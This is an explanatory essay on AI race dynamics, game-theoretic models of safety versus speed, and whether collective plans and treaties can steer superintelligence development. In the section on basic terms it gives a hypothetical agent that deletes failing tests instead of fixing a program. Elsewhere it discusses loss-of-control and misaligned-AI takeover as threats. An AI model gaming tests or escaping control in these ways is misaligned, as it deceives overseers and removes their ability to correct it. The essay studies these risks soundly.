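# Can collective proposals and international coordination steer superintelligent AI toward good outcomes?

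## What is the problem, and what would it mean to steer AI collectively?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it, but companies in the United States and China are competing to build more capable AI. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, warned in late 2026 that superintelligence is coming soon. If Wang is right, a great deal depends on how people build it, how fast, and with what safeguards. A few companies now make most of those decisions.

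One response is to make them collectively. People inside and outside the companies propose plans, and companies and governments then coordinate on one, each adjusting what it does on the understanding that the others will do the same. The aim is to lower the risk that one actor builds superintelligence ahead of everyone else, or that anyone builds it without adequate safeguards. Besides good ideas, this requires somebody to recognize which ideas are good, get rivals to accept them, and hold those rivals to their commitments for years.

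### Basic terms

"Nearly all" is the demanding part of the definition of superintelligence. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's Claude model to complete a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026) reports that he published about 17 million lines of code with the proof, and that the institutions concerned confirmed it by formal verification, in which a computer checks every step. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models ordinary tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. AI of this kind is superhuman at some things but falls short of superintelligence, which would have to outdo the best mathematicians and also, say, the best diplomats.

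The phrase has a much wider meaning in US government documents. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition, which refers to the definition of AI already in US law. That covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", including a spam filter. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). When the Department of Energy announces awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", it therefore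 means present-day AI tools, one of which helps researchers reason about what lies underground. Senator Bernie Sanders meant the older, narrower sense when he called on Congress in December to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Spelling is a rough guide to which sense is meant, since the industry usually writes one word and the White House writes two, with capitals.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to make a program pass a set of tests. A misaligned agent might delete the failing tests instead of repairing the program. Engineers can catch that and fix it. If the system understood its situation much better than they did, they might not catch it, or might no longer be able to undo what it had done.

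An AI race is a competition to build more capable AI first, in which cautious competitors fall behind. A company that spends three extra months on safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if both would have preferred to run the tests. Game theorists have modeled this formally. Countries face the same pressure. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes the United States and China racing to develop more powerful models while both voice concern about the risks.

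The worry about the AI race is that the winner might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. For example, a government would have one if its AI could disable every other country's weapons and communications before anyone could respond. No lead in AI today comes close to that.

A small lead could grow, however, through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. Each model finds better ways to train its successor. Suppose two developers are three months apart and progress at the same pace until the leader's AI speeds up its research tenfold. In the three months the follower takes to reach the point where the leader's speedup began, the leader makes thirty months' worth of progress at the old pace. The tenfold figure is only an illustration, and the follower's AI might speed up its research too, but the possibility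 of such a speedup explains why people who study the subject care about gaps that would be trivial in most industries.

### Who is building frontier AI, and how close they are

A frontier company is one that trains the most capable AI models of its time. In late 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, mostly compete with each other at the frontier. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) also lists xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia among the American developers, and a much larger number of Chinese ones, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance.

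The three leading AI developers are very close on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top spot, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon just behind on 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 against GPT-6 Astra's 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, joined it at the top before the end of the month. Epoch AI likens an eight-point difference to the step from OpenAI's GPT-5 to its GPT-5.5. On these scores, Anthropic and OpenAI are about level, Google's October model is one such step behind them, and a lead can disappear within weeks.

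The gap between countries is wider, and people disagree about how wide. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one set of web-interface coding tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this to mean that estimates of a months-long American lead no longer held.

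That was premature. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The test was preliminary and covered only hacking, but Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, also trailed on a broader index. It scored 55, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page, and in early December EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points below the top closed models. China seems to be some months behind overall, but level or ahead on particular tasks. These comparisons cover only released models, so they leave out any that either side is holding back.

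According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72% of the world's AI compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, has ended up in the United States since 2022, and about 10% in China. Yet this sevenfold difference in compute goes with a difference of only months in capability. This could mean that compute matters less than people think, or that the American lead will grow once the extra chips have had their effect.

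The number of developers matters for coordination as much as the size of the gaps between them. An agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would cover the leaders but leave out dozens of companies a few months behind, and newcomers keep arriving. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, released its LongCat 2.0 model in June 2026. By the end of that month it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. According to Gul, Meituan trained it entirely on Chinese chips. Anyone drafting a treaty in May would have had no reason to invite Meituan. If the lag really is seven or eight months and the leaders stopped for a year, followers who carried on would catch up before the year was over.

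### Two dangers, and why the remedies conflict

Plans for superintelligence try to prevent two different disasters. One is concentration of power, in which a single company, government or small group gets a system that does exactly what it is told and uses it to dominate everyone else. The other is loss of control, in which someone builds a system they cannot control. Who builds superintelligence first matters a great deal for concentration of power but hardly matters for loss of control, since an uncontrollable system is as dangerous to its makers as to their rivals.

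Wang warned in late 2026 that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or alongside a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Meta is behind the three leaders and might gain from limits that slow them down, which is a reason to look for the argument behind the warning but hardly a reason to dismiss it.

Someone worried mainly about loss of control will want few developers, because every additional team is another chance for a fatal mistake and competing teams are tempted to hurry. The extreme case is a single project with no competitors, which can take as long as it needs. But whoever runs that project stands to gain a decisive strategic advantage, with no rival of similar strength to restrain them.

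Someone worried mainly about concentration of power will want the opposite, with capable AI in many hands. One way to do this is to release open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. The risks are already visible. Researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, the security fixes for the Firefox browser before those fixes had reached users. Without human help, it reverse-engineered the fixes to build working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each, as Bogaart and colleagues describe. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests, and Moonshot planned to make the model downloadable within two weeks of its release. These cases show how hard it is to keep a dangerous ability away from careless or hostile users once the weights are public, though neither involved a system escaping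 control. It would be just as hard to keep those users away from a model that was itself the hazard.

By definition, an aligned system does what its developers or users intend. Success in alignment research therefore makes loss of control less likely, but it does not settle whose intentions the system serves, and an obedient superintelligence could help a would-be dictator take power.

The conflict is only partial. Outside inspection of whoever trains the largest models would help against both dangers, because inspectors can look for unsafe systems and for secret instructions that make a system loyal to one person. Requiring several independent parties to approve a system's use would also help, if its developers can control it in the first place. But a plan's supporters ought to be able to say which danger they fear more and how their plan affects the other.

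### Proposing, endorsing and binding

A collective proposal is a plan for AI development that many people or organisations wrote, chose or endorsed. People can support such a plan without committing to carry it out, though the two are easily confused.

A party risks little by making a proposal. Xinhua reported that on 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for an international framework for managing AI risk, backed by a credible and independent oversight mechanism. A government that welcomed this proposal in a speech would be endorsing it, and would risk some embarrassment if it later did the opposite. A party is bound once it accepts a definite penalty for breaking the agreement, such as a fine, a lost licence or the loss of access to chips. The penalty is meant to make defection, which means breaking an agreement openly or in secret to gain an advantage, less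 attractive than complying.

Formally binding rules can still fail to change what people do. Trump's order on terminology, for example, directly told agencies under his authority which words to use, a simple matter. More than two months later, Giella found that officials were mostly complying, but "AI" was still scattered through the web pages of the State and Energy Departments. Governor Gavin Newsom of California had meanwhile ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Rival companies and governments have far stronger reasons to resist limits on AI than civil servants have to keep using an abbreviation.

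### The chain from plan to result

For a collective proposal to change how superintelligence turns out, four things have to happen in order. Someone must produce a good plan, meaning one that would really lower the risks if people followed it. The people with influence must recognise it as good among all the competing plans. The companies and governments that matter must adopt it. And they must keep to it for as long as the danger lasts. The chance that all four happen is a product:

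P(success) = P(produced) × P(recognised, if produced) × P(adopted, if recognised) × P(kept, if adopted)

If each of the four steps has a 50% chance of succeeding once the previous one has, the whole chain succeeds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625 of the time, or about 6%. This isn't a forecast, since nobody knows the real probabilities and things might also go well by luck without any agreement. But it shows how little improving one step can do alone. If a contest or assembly made a good plan certain, the overall chance would rise to only 12.5%, and better planning couldn't raise it further. Raising all four steps from 50% to 60% would do slightly better, at 13%. For even odds overall, each step would need a chance of about 84%.

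How much effort to put into finding good plans depends on how scarce one thinks they are. Someone who gives this first step only a 10% chance should care a lot more about it, because success there could multiply the overall chance of success by ten. If one thinks instead that good plans already exist and governments ignore them, nearly all the effort should go into the later steps. These different starting estimates probably explain much of the disagreement about whether the world needs more proposals.

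The steps also affect one another. People may be more willing to adopt a plan they helped to write. If wide participation raised the chances of producing and of adopting a good plan from 50% to 70% each, total success would rise from about 6% to about 12%, almost as much as if a good plan were certain to be produced. But wide participation could also lower the chance of success by generating too many proposals. If this raised the chance that a good one exists to 90% but cut the chance that anyone recognises it to 25%, total success would fall to between 5% and 6%.

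Unlike the other steps, keeping an agreement is something the parties have to manage every year. An agreement with a 93% chance of surviving any given year has only about an even chance of lasting ten years.

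## Why might rivals build superintelligence with too little safety?

Rivals in the AI race may skimp on safety tests that all of them would prefer to run, because each controls only its own level of care but is affected by everyone's. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, helps work out when this leads to recklessness and what would have to change to prevent it.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

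Suppose two countries, A and B, can each race to superintelligence or hold back. According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), people who favour racing see this choice as a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field.) The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each country, with A's payoff first.

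| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise even if it were sure the other would keep it.

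Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a race to superintelligence is really a different game, which they call a trust dilemma and which most people know as the stag hunt. In the story behind the name, two hunters can catch a stag only together, though either could catch a hare alone. Their payoffs are:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
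| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A now does best by holding back too, but if B races, A still does best by racing. Both holding back and both racing are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. Neither side wants a race, but fear that the other will race could still start one.

To avoid that, each side needs enough trust in the other to hold back. Let p be the chance that B holds back. Holding back gives A an average of 10p, and racing gives it 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better if p is above 1/9, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, p would have to be above 50%. The worse a race looks compared with mutual restraint, the less trust A needs, which is why Katzke and Futerman think that even quite imperfect checks on compliance could sustain an agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma,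 no amount of trust is enough, so an agreement has to include penalties that change the payoffs.

The same rivals may be playing both games at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and adopting safe practices as a stag hunt.

The game rivals face also depends on how dangerous the technology is. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, shows this with a model in which two players decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1, and each process does expected damage r to both players. If r is 1/4, both players start and each ends up with 1/2, which is better than the 0 they would get if neither started. If r is 3/4, they face a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who starts alone gains 1/4, but if both start, each loses 1/2. If r is 3/2, the damage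 a player would do to itself by starting exceeds the benefit, so neither has any reason to start.

The dilemma exists only when r is between 1/2 and 1. Two governments that disagree about whether to race may therefore reason equally well but estimate the danger differently.

All this assumes that two processes are twice as dangerous as one. Conitzer also tries the opposite assumption, that either all such processes end in catastrophe or none do, so a second one adds no risk. With r at 3/2, the game then becomes a stag hunt, and it stays one however large r gets. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone. But if one is going to light candles anyway, the other might as well enjoy candlelight too, since more candles won't change whether the house burns down.

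People in AI companies sometimes defend their work by saying that others will build the technology regardless, so they may as well take part. The argument works only if another participant adds no danger. If different teams' systems can fail for different reasons, or if a new competitor makes the others hurry, taking part adds danger. Conitzer thinks the right model is probably somewhere between these two cases.

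### "Racing to the precipice"

Real developers have more than two options, since they can take more or less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. In the model, several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each has a capability c and picks a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels don't matter, because their systems never get built.

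A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, but if e = 1, a rival's safe success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D (the paper writes Δ). Suppose the leader picks safety level s. To overtake, the follower must make up the whole difference by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. It would then win, and succeed with a probability of about s − D. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect s × (1 − e). The follower therefore stays behind as long as

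s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without losing first place. It picks s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1, and the risk of disaster is whatever remains. For a lead of 0.2:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The more capable team wins in all three cases, but having a rival can raise the risk from zero to 80% because the leader gives up safety to stay ahead.

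In this model, a longer lead or less enmity reduces the risk. At e = 1, doubling D to 0.4 lowers the risk from 80% to 60%, and halving enmity instead has the same effect. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. A promise to share the winner's profits, the subject of *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), would also make losing less painful.

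D is a company's lead divided by the delay that full safety would cause, so a short lead doesn't always mean a small D. In late 2026 the top American companies were within weeks of each other, but that alone doesn't determine D. If full safety would delay a company by ten months, a two-month lead is a D of 0.2. If it would delay the company by only two months, the same lead is a D of 1, and the company can choose full safety at any level of enmity up to 1. Faster precautions would therefore have the same effect as a longer lead. Nobody knows how much delay full safety would require for a superintelligence, or whether any delay would be enough to achieve it.

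### More teams and more information

To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues let each team's capability fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ with equal likelihood. When μ is large, differences in capability matter more than anything a team can gain by cutting corners on safety. They compare three cases, where teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's.

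If nobody knows anything, all n teams face the same choice. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But a team wins 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at s = μ/(en), again capped at 1. The other two cases take more algebra. For μ = 2 and e = 1, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

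| Teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More competitors usually raise the risk of disaster. The exception is a race in which teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. At μ = 10, the risk is 1.3% with two teams but 0.5% with five. Only a team that knows it is weak takes big risks in such a race, and it hardly ever beats four others.

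The effect of information surprised the paper's authors. Teams that know nothing are the most careful, since they can't tell whether cutting corners would win them the race or just make their own victory more dangerous. Once a leader can see a rival close behind, it knows that it has to hurry. (With little enmity and a small μ, though, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.)

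Bostrom applied this reasoning to openness in a 2017 article, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. Publishing code and scientific results helps followers catch up, which makes the race tighter when powerful AI arrives and leaves the leader less time for precautions. Publishing safety methods, however, makes the rivals who copy them safer. Secrecy has drawbacks too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks, and that racing would also hinder cooperation between the United States and China on safety research.

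### What later models change

In the original model, the country with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a higher score only improves the odds, by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. At a decisiveness of 6, for example, a country whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 77% of the time. As decisiveness grows without limit, the formula for the leader's safety becomes D/e, the same as in the original model.

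Races are usually more dangerous when they are decisive, meaning that small leads settle them, because cutting safety a little then raises the chance of winning a lot. The finding about information holds only in decisive races, where it is more dangerous for rivals to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. When luck matters more, knowing each other's capabilities is safer. In the plotted example, the switch comes at a decisiveness of about 6.

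They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. One well-chosen case can't confirm a model, but this one shows how not knowing a rival's real position can speed up a race, and it should make anyone hesitate to recommend secrecy based on the 2013 paper.

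It is hard to say whether a small lead would decide a race to superintelligence. Research involves plenty of luck, which suggests that small leads would matter less. But they would matter a great deal if recursive self-improvement can turn a lead of weeks into an insurmountable one.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) added time to the race model. Two countries gradually learn to use a risky technology safely, and at each stage they decide whether to deploy it or wait. In this model, a close race isn't always the most dangerous one. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is too weak to have much chance, the follower waits unless it catches up. But a capable follower that strongly wants to avoid losing will risk deploying early, and the danger then falls if it catches up.

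They also found that safety research can backfire. As an invented example, suppose two companies could each deploy a powerful system with a 25% risk of disaster or a weaker one with a 5% risk, and both choose the weaker one. Then a breakthrough cuts the risk of the powerful system to 15%. If that is low enough to tempt them, both may switch, which would triple the risk each one takes. Drivers with better brakes may drive faster for the same reason. Research that made safety easier to achieve would reduce the risk in the 2013 model, but in this one the effect depends on whether developers respond by deploying more powerful systems.

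Han and colleagues used evolutionary models, in which successful strategies spread as others copy them. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams need a certain number of rounds of development to win. Safe teams pay for precautions each round and advance at normal speed, while unsafe teams skip that expense and advance faster. In the follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams also share the income from the AI market in proportion to their speed, so a reckless company earns more during the race and is more likely to win it, which seems realistic. However, the risk in the 2019 model falls only on the team that took it, so a careful team may profit when a careless one fails. Careful teams would get no such reward in a catastrophe that struck everyone, so models of this kind probably understate the temptation to be reckless with superintelligence.

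*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises two models from the same year that come closer to the present situation. In the first, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting an industry among more companies shifted its resources toward speed, which supports the older warning about the number of competitors. In the second, by Fudenberg and Koh, two companies chose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. When the risk was low they could race forever, and when it was high they did not race, much as in Conitzer's tables. Hidden capabilities made it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Overall, the models give broadly similar results on enmity and, with exceptions, on the number of competitors, but they differ on whether rivals should know more about each other.

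### Races played by people

Models show what perfectly calculating players would do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), real people played a simplified race, choosing between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this type played by AI models. In that game, a safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, then has a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. Each unsafe move raises the chance that the company loses all its earnings, including the prize.

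The human players responded to their opponent's last move, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. Their general appetite for risk did not fully explain their choices. This fits the frustrated follower in Stafford and colleagues' model better than the 2013 model, in which the follower gives way and the danger comes from the leader. The stakes were far lower than in a real AI race, and, as in Han's model, choosing Unsafe endangered only the player who chose it.

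Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to transformative AI, is a richer but much less controlled source. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play governments (the United States and China) and two play technology companies. Each turn represents two years. The teams choose up to two policy actions, openly or in secret, and divide their research effort among projects, some of which make AI more capable and some safer. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. Most games had between 8 and 12 players, and at least 39 of the 43 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

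In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever did. Players in the role of companies often spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was, then cut corners near the end. In quite a few games, the losing side launched an attack to stop the leader. In a few games, players agreed to slow down or build the technology jointly, but usually at least one party secretly broke the agreement.

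But some games went well, and these almost always involved coordination between countries or companies. Players often averted a catastrophe by pausing before the most advanced stage, but they never stopped once victory was a single decision away. This suggests that an agreement has a better chance if it takes effect well before anyone is close to winning.

That inference is weakly supported. The three facilitators also designed the game, judged the players' moves and helped write the study. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied on client reports and memory for the rest. They built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and they gave teams victory conditions, so some racing was bound to happen. Players had also come to see an exciting story, and a bad ending harmed no one. A company's board might be more cautious than players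 in the last half hour of a workshop, but it would also have investors to answer to and years of work at stake, which could make it less cautious.

### The case for racing

Some people think racing is the right policy rather than a trap. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing powerful AI before authoritarian ones such as China. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop it first, and the government's 2025 AI Action Plan called it imperative for America and its allies to win the race. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it, the case for racing assumes that very powerful AI is possible soon, that whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who that is, and that other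 countries are racing or will be.

Supporters can add that if aligned AI could cure diseases and raise living standards, delaying it would leave people to suffer and die in the meantime. Researchers may also need powerful systems to study, or to help with the research, before they can learn to align them. If so, slowing the race would also slow progress on safety. To anyone who believes these four assumptions, holding back while a dictatorship presses on looks like the reckless choice.

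Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that even if all this is true, the winner is also in danger. They list five possible catastrophes: a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of aligned AI by whoever controls it, a preventive war, a cascade of social breakdowns, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Alignment research alone addresses only the first. Preventing the others also requires laws, treaties and institutions, which are slow to build.

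They also question whether racing helps safety research. Much of that research consists of tests meant to show when a system is too dangerous, which are of little use to a developer under too much pressure to stop. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers get half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. A supporter of racing could answer that AI systems doing the research at great speed will need less time. Conitzer is sceptical of leaving the work to them. If people hand alignment research over to AI completely, building the AI that does it is their last piece of alignment work, and they have to get it right. Conitzer's impression is that even enthusiasts for this approach don't feel ready for recursive self-improvement today.

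Winning the race may also bring less advantage than it seems to. A decisive advantage probably requires a large lead, and large leads are hard to keep. Rivals can steal a model, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only level two or three on a five-level security scale, whose top level would keep out the most capable states. Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States won't keep its lead if China can steal its research. But if China can't, and believes the United States is about to gain permanent military superiority, it may attack the data centres while it still can.

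Even winning the race outright might defeat the purpose of racing. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to overpower every foreign army would give the few people who controlled it the same power over their own country. A fast, secret race would leave Congress and the courts little chance to prevent that.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these arguments to revise their original prisoner's dilemma. They lower the value of a race between the two countries from 2 to 1 because of the dangers, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the prize is uncertain. Racing alone is then worth no more than mutual restraint, so they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

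That is true only in the strict sense. On the revised numbers, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but still does better by racing if its rival races, so it should race if it has any doubt about its rival. The game becomes a stag hunt only if mutual restraint is clearly better than racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect cooperation to bring further benefits, such as joint safety research, which could be enough to make it so. Katzke and Futerman give mutual restraint a much larger advantage, valuing it at 10 and racing alone at 2. Those values seem right if a race carries a substantial chance of war or loss of control. A president who put those dangers at 1% would assign different payoffs, and nothing in the payoff tables could prove that estimate wrong.

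The other side might race regardless of what a country does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain of this. They deny that anyone can be certain, and they argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race by convincing it that it has no choice. In 2025 they thought no real race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and anyone could download many of the leading models. That view is harder to defend at the end of 2026, when news agencies routinely describe the two countries as racing, though Chinese companies still give away some of their best models.

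Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government might reason. Suppose the United States is on the verge of building superintelligence and believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about national survival will go ahead, accepting a 10% chance of human extinction because holding back looks twice as dangerous. But if an agreement could cut the 20% chance to 5%, the same government would hold back.

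## Does inviting many people to propose plans produce better plans?

Any agreement that persuades rivals to hold back has to start as somebody's plan. Inviting many people to propose plans seems likely to produce a better one, since a good idea could come from anyone, but how much it helps depends on how the proposals are used. Somebody usually has to choose among plans, whereas an organiser can average people's guesses of a number and often get a good answer.

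### Averaging guesses

Suppose three people guess that a treaty will take 10, 20 and 60 months to negotiate, and it takes 25. Their average guess is 30, which is off by 5. Statisticians often square errors so that large mistakes count for much more than small ones, and the crowd's squared error is 25.

The three people's squared errors are 225, 25 and 1,225, which average 491.7. Their guesses differ from the crowd's average guess of 30 by 20, 10 and 30. The squares of those differences average 466.7, which is a measure of the crowd's diversity. Subtracting this diversity from the average squared error gives 491.7 − 466.7 = 25, which is the crowd's squared error.

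This works for any set of guesses:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls this the Diversity Prediction Theorem. Since diversity can't be negative, the crowd's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error. The crowd won't necessarily beat its best member, though. In this example, the person who guessed 20 did just as well as the crowd.

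Under this formula, a more diverse crowd can be less accurate. Romaniega (2023) points out in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that changing the guesses changes both terms. If the third person says 90 instead of 60, diversity rises from 466.7 to 1,266.7, but the average individual error rises from 491.7 to 1,491.7, so the crowd's squared error rises from 25 to 225. Extra diversity helps only if it exceeds the increase in average individual error.

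The formula also depends on squaring the errors. The essay *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* argues that it therefore reflects the shape of squared error more than the value of disagreement. If two people disagree about the combination of a safe and one of them is right, picking one of their answers at random opens the safe half the time, but averaging their answers never does.

A compromise between two plans for superintelligence can have the drawbacks of both. For example, if one plan calls for a single international project and another for dozens of rival developers, a compromise might allow three developers. That could produce a race and still leave power in very few hands.

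### Choosing a plan

If plans can't be averaged, more entries help only to the extent that judges can tell which is best. Suppose plan quality follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with most plans near the average and a few much better or worse. The standard deviation measures the spread, and about two thirds of plans are within one standard deviation of the average. Judges who could see quality perfectly would pick a winner about 1.5 standard deviations above average from 10 entries, and about 2.5 above from 100.

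If the judges' errors are as large as the real differences in quality, the top score among 10 entries will be about 2.2 standard deviations above average, but typically only half of that reflects quality. The other half is judging error in the entry's favour. The chosen plan is therefore about 1.1 standard deviations above average in quality. With 100 entries, it is about 1.8 above, a gain of 0.7.

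Auctions have the same problem. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) add in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that the highest estimate overshoots by more as the number of estimates grows. A bigger contest should produce a better winner, but its organisers will also overrate that winner by more.

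Organisers can't average plans, but they can average the judges' scores. This table gives the winning plan's expected quality, in standard deviations above average, assuming that judges err independently and that each judge's errors are as large as the differences in quality between plans.

| Entries | Perfect judging | One judge | Four judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
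| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

With 100 entries and one judge, hiring three more judges helps almost as much as attracting 900 more entries. But if the judges all know each other and admire the same sort of plan, they will make the same mistakes, and four judges will be hardly better than one.

Judges of plans for superintelligence probably make large errors, because nobody has tried any of the plans. If one judge's errors were three times as large as the differences in quality between plans, the winner among 100 entries would be only 0.8 standard deviations better than the average plan. *The more the merrier?*, a study of groups whose members work separately, similarly found that large groups might not be preferable for complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is right.

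Plan quality may not follow a bell curve. If nearly all plans are useless and one in a thousand would work, a contest with 10 entries will almost certainly contain no plan that works, so a wide search is worth much more than it would be under a bell curve. The judges would still have to recognise a plan that works.

### Do diverse groups solve problems better?

People can also improve each other's plans instead of competing. Hong and Page (2004) argued influentially, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, that a varied group does this better than a group of the most able people.

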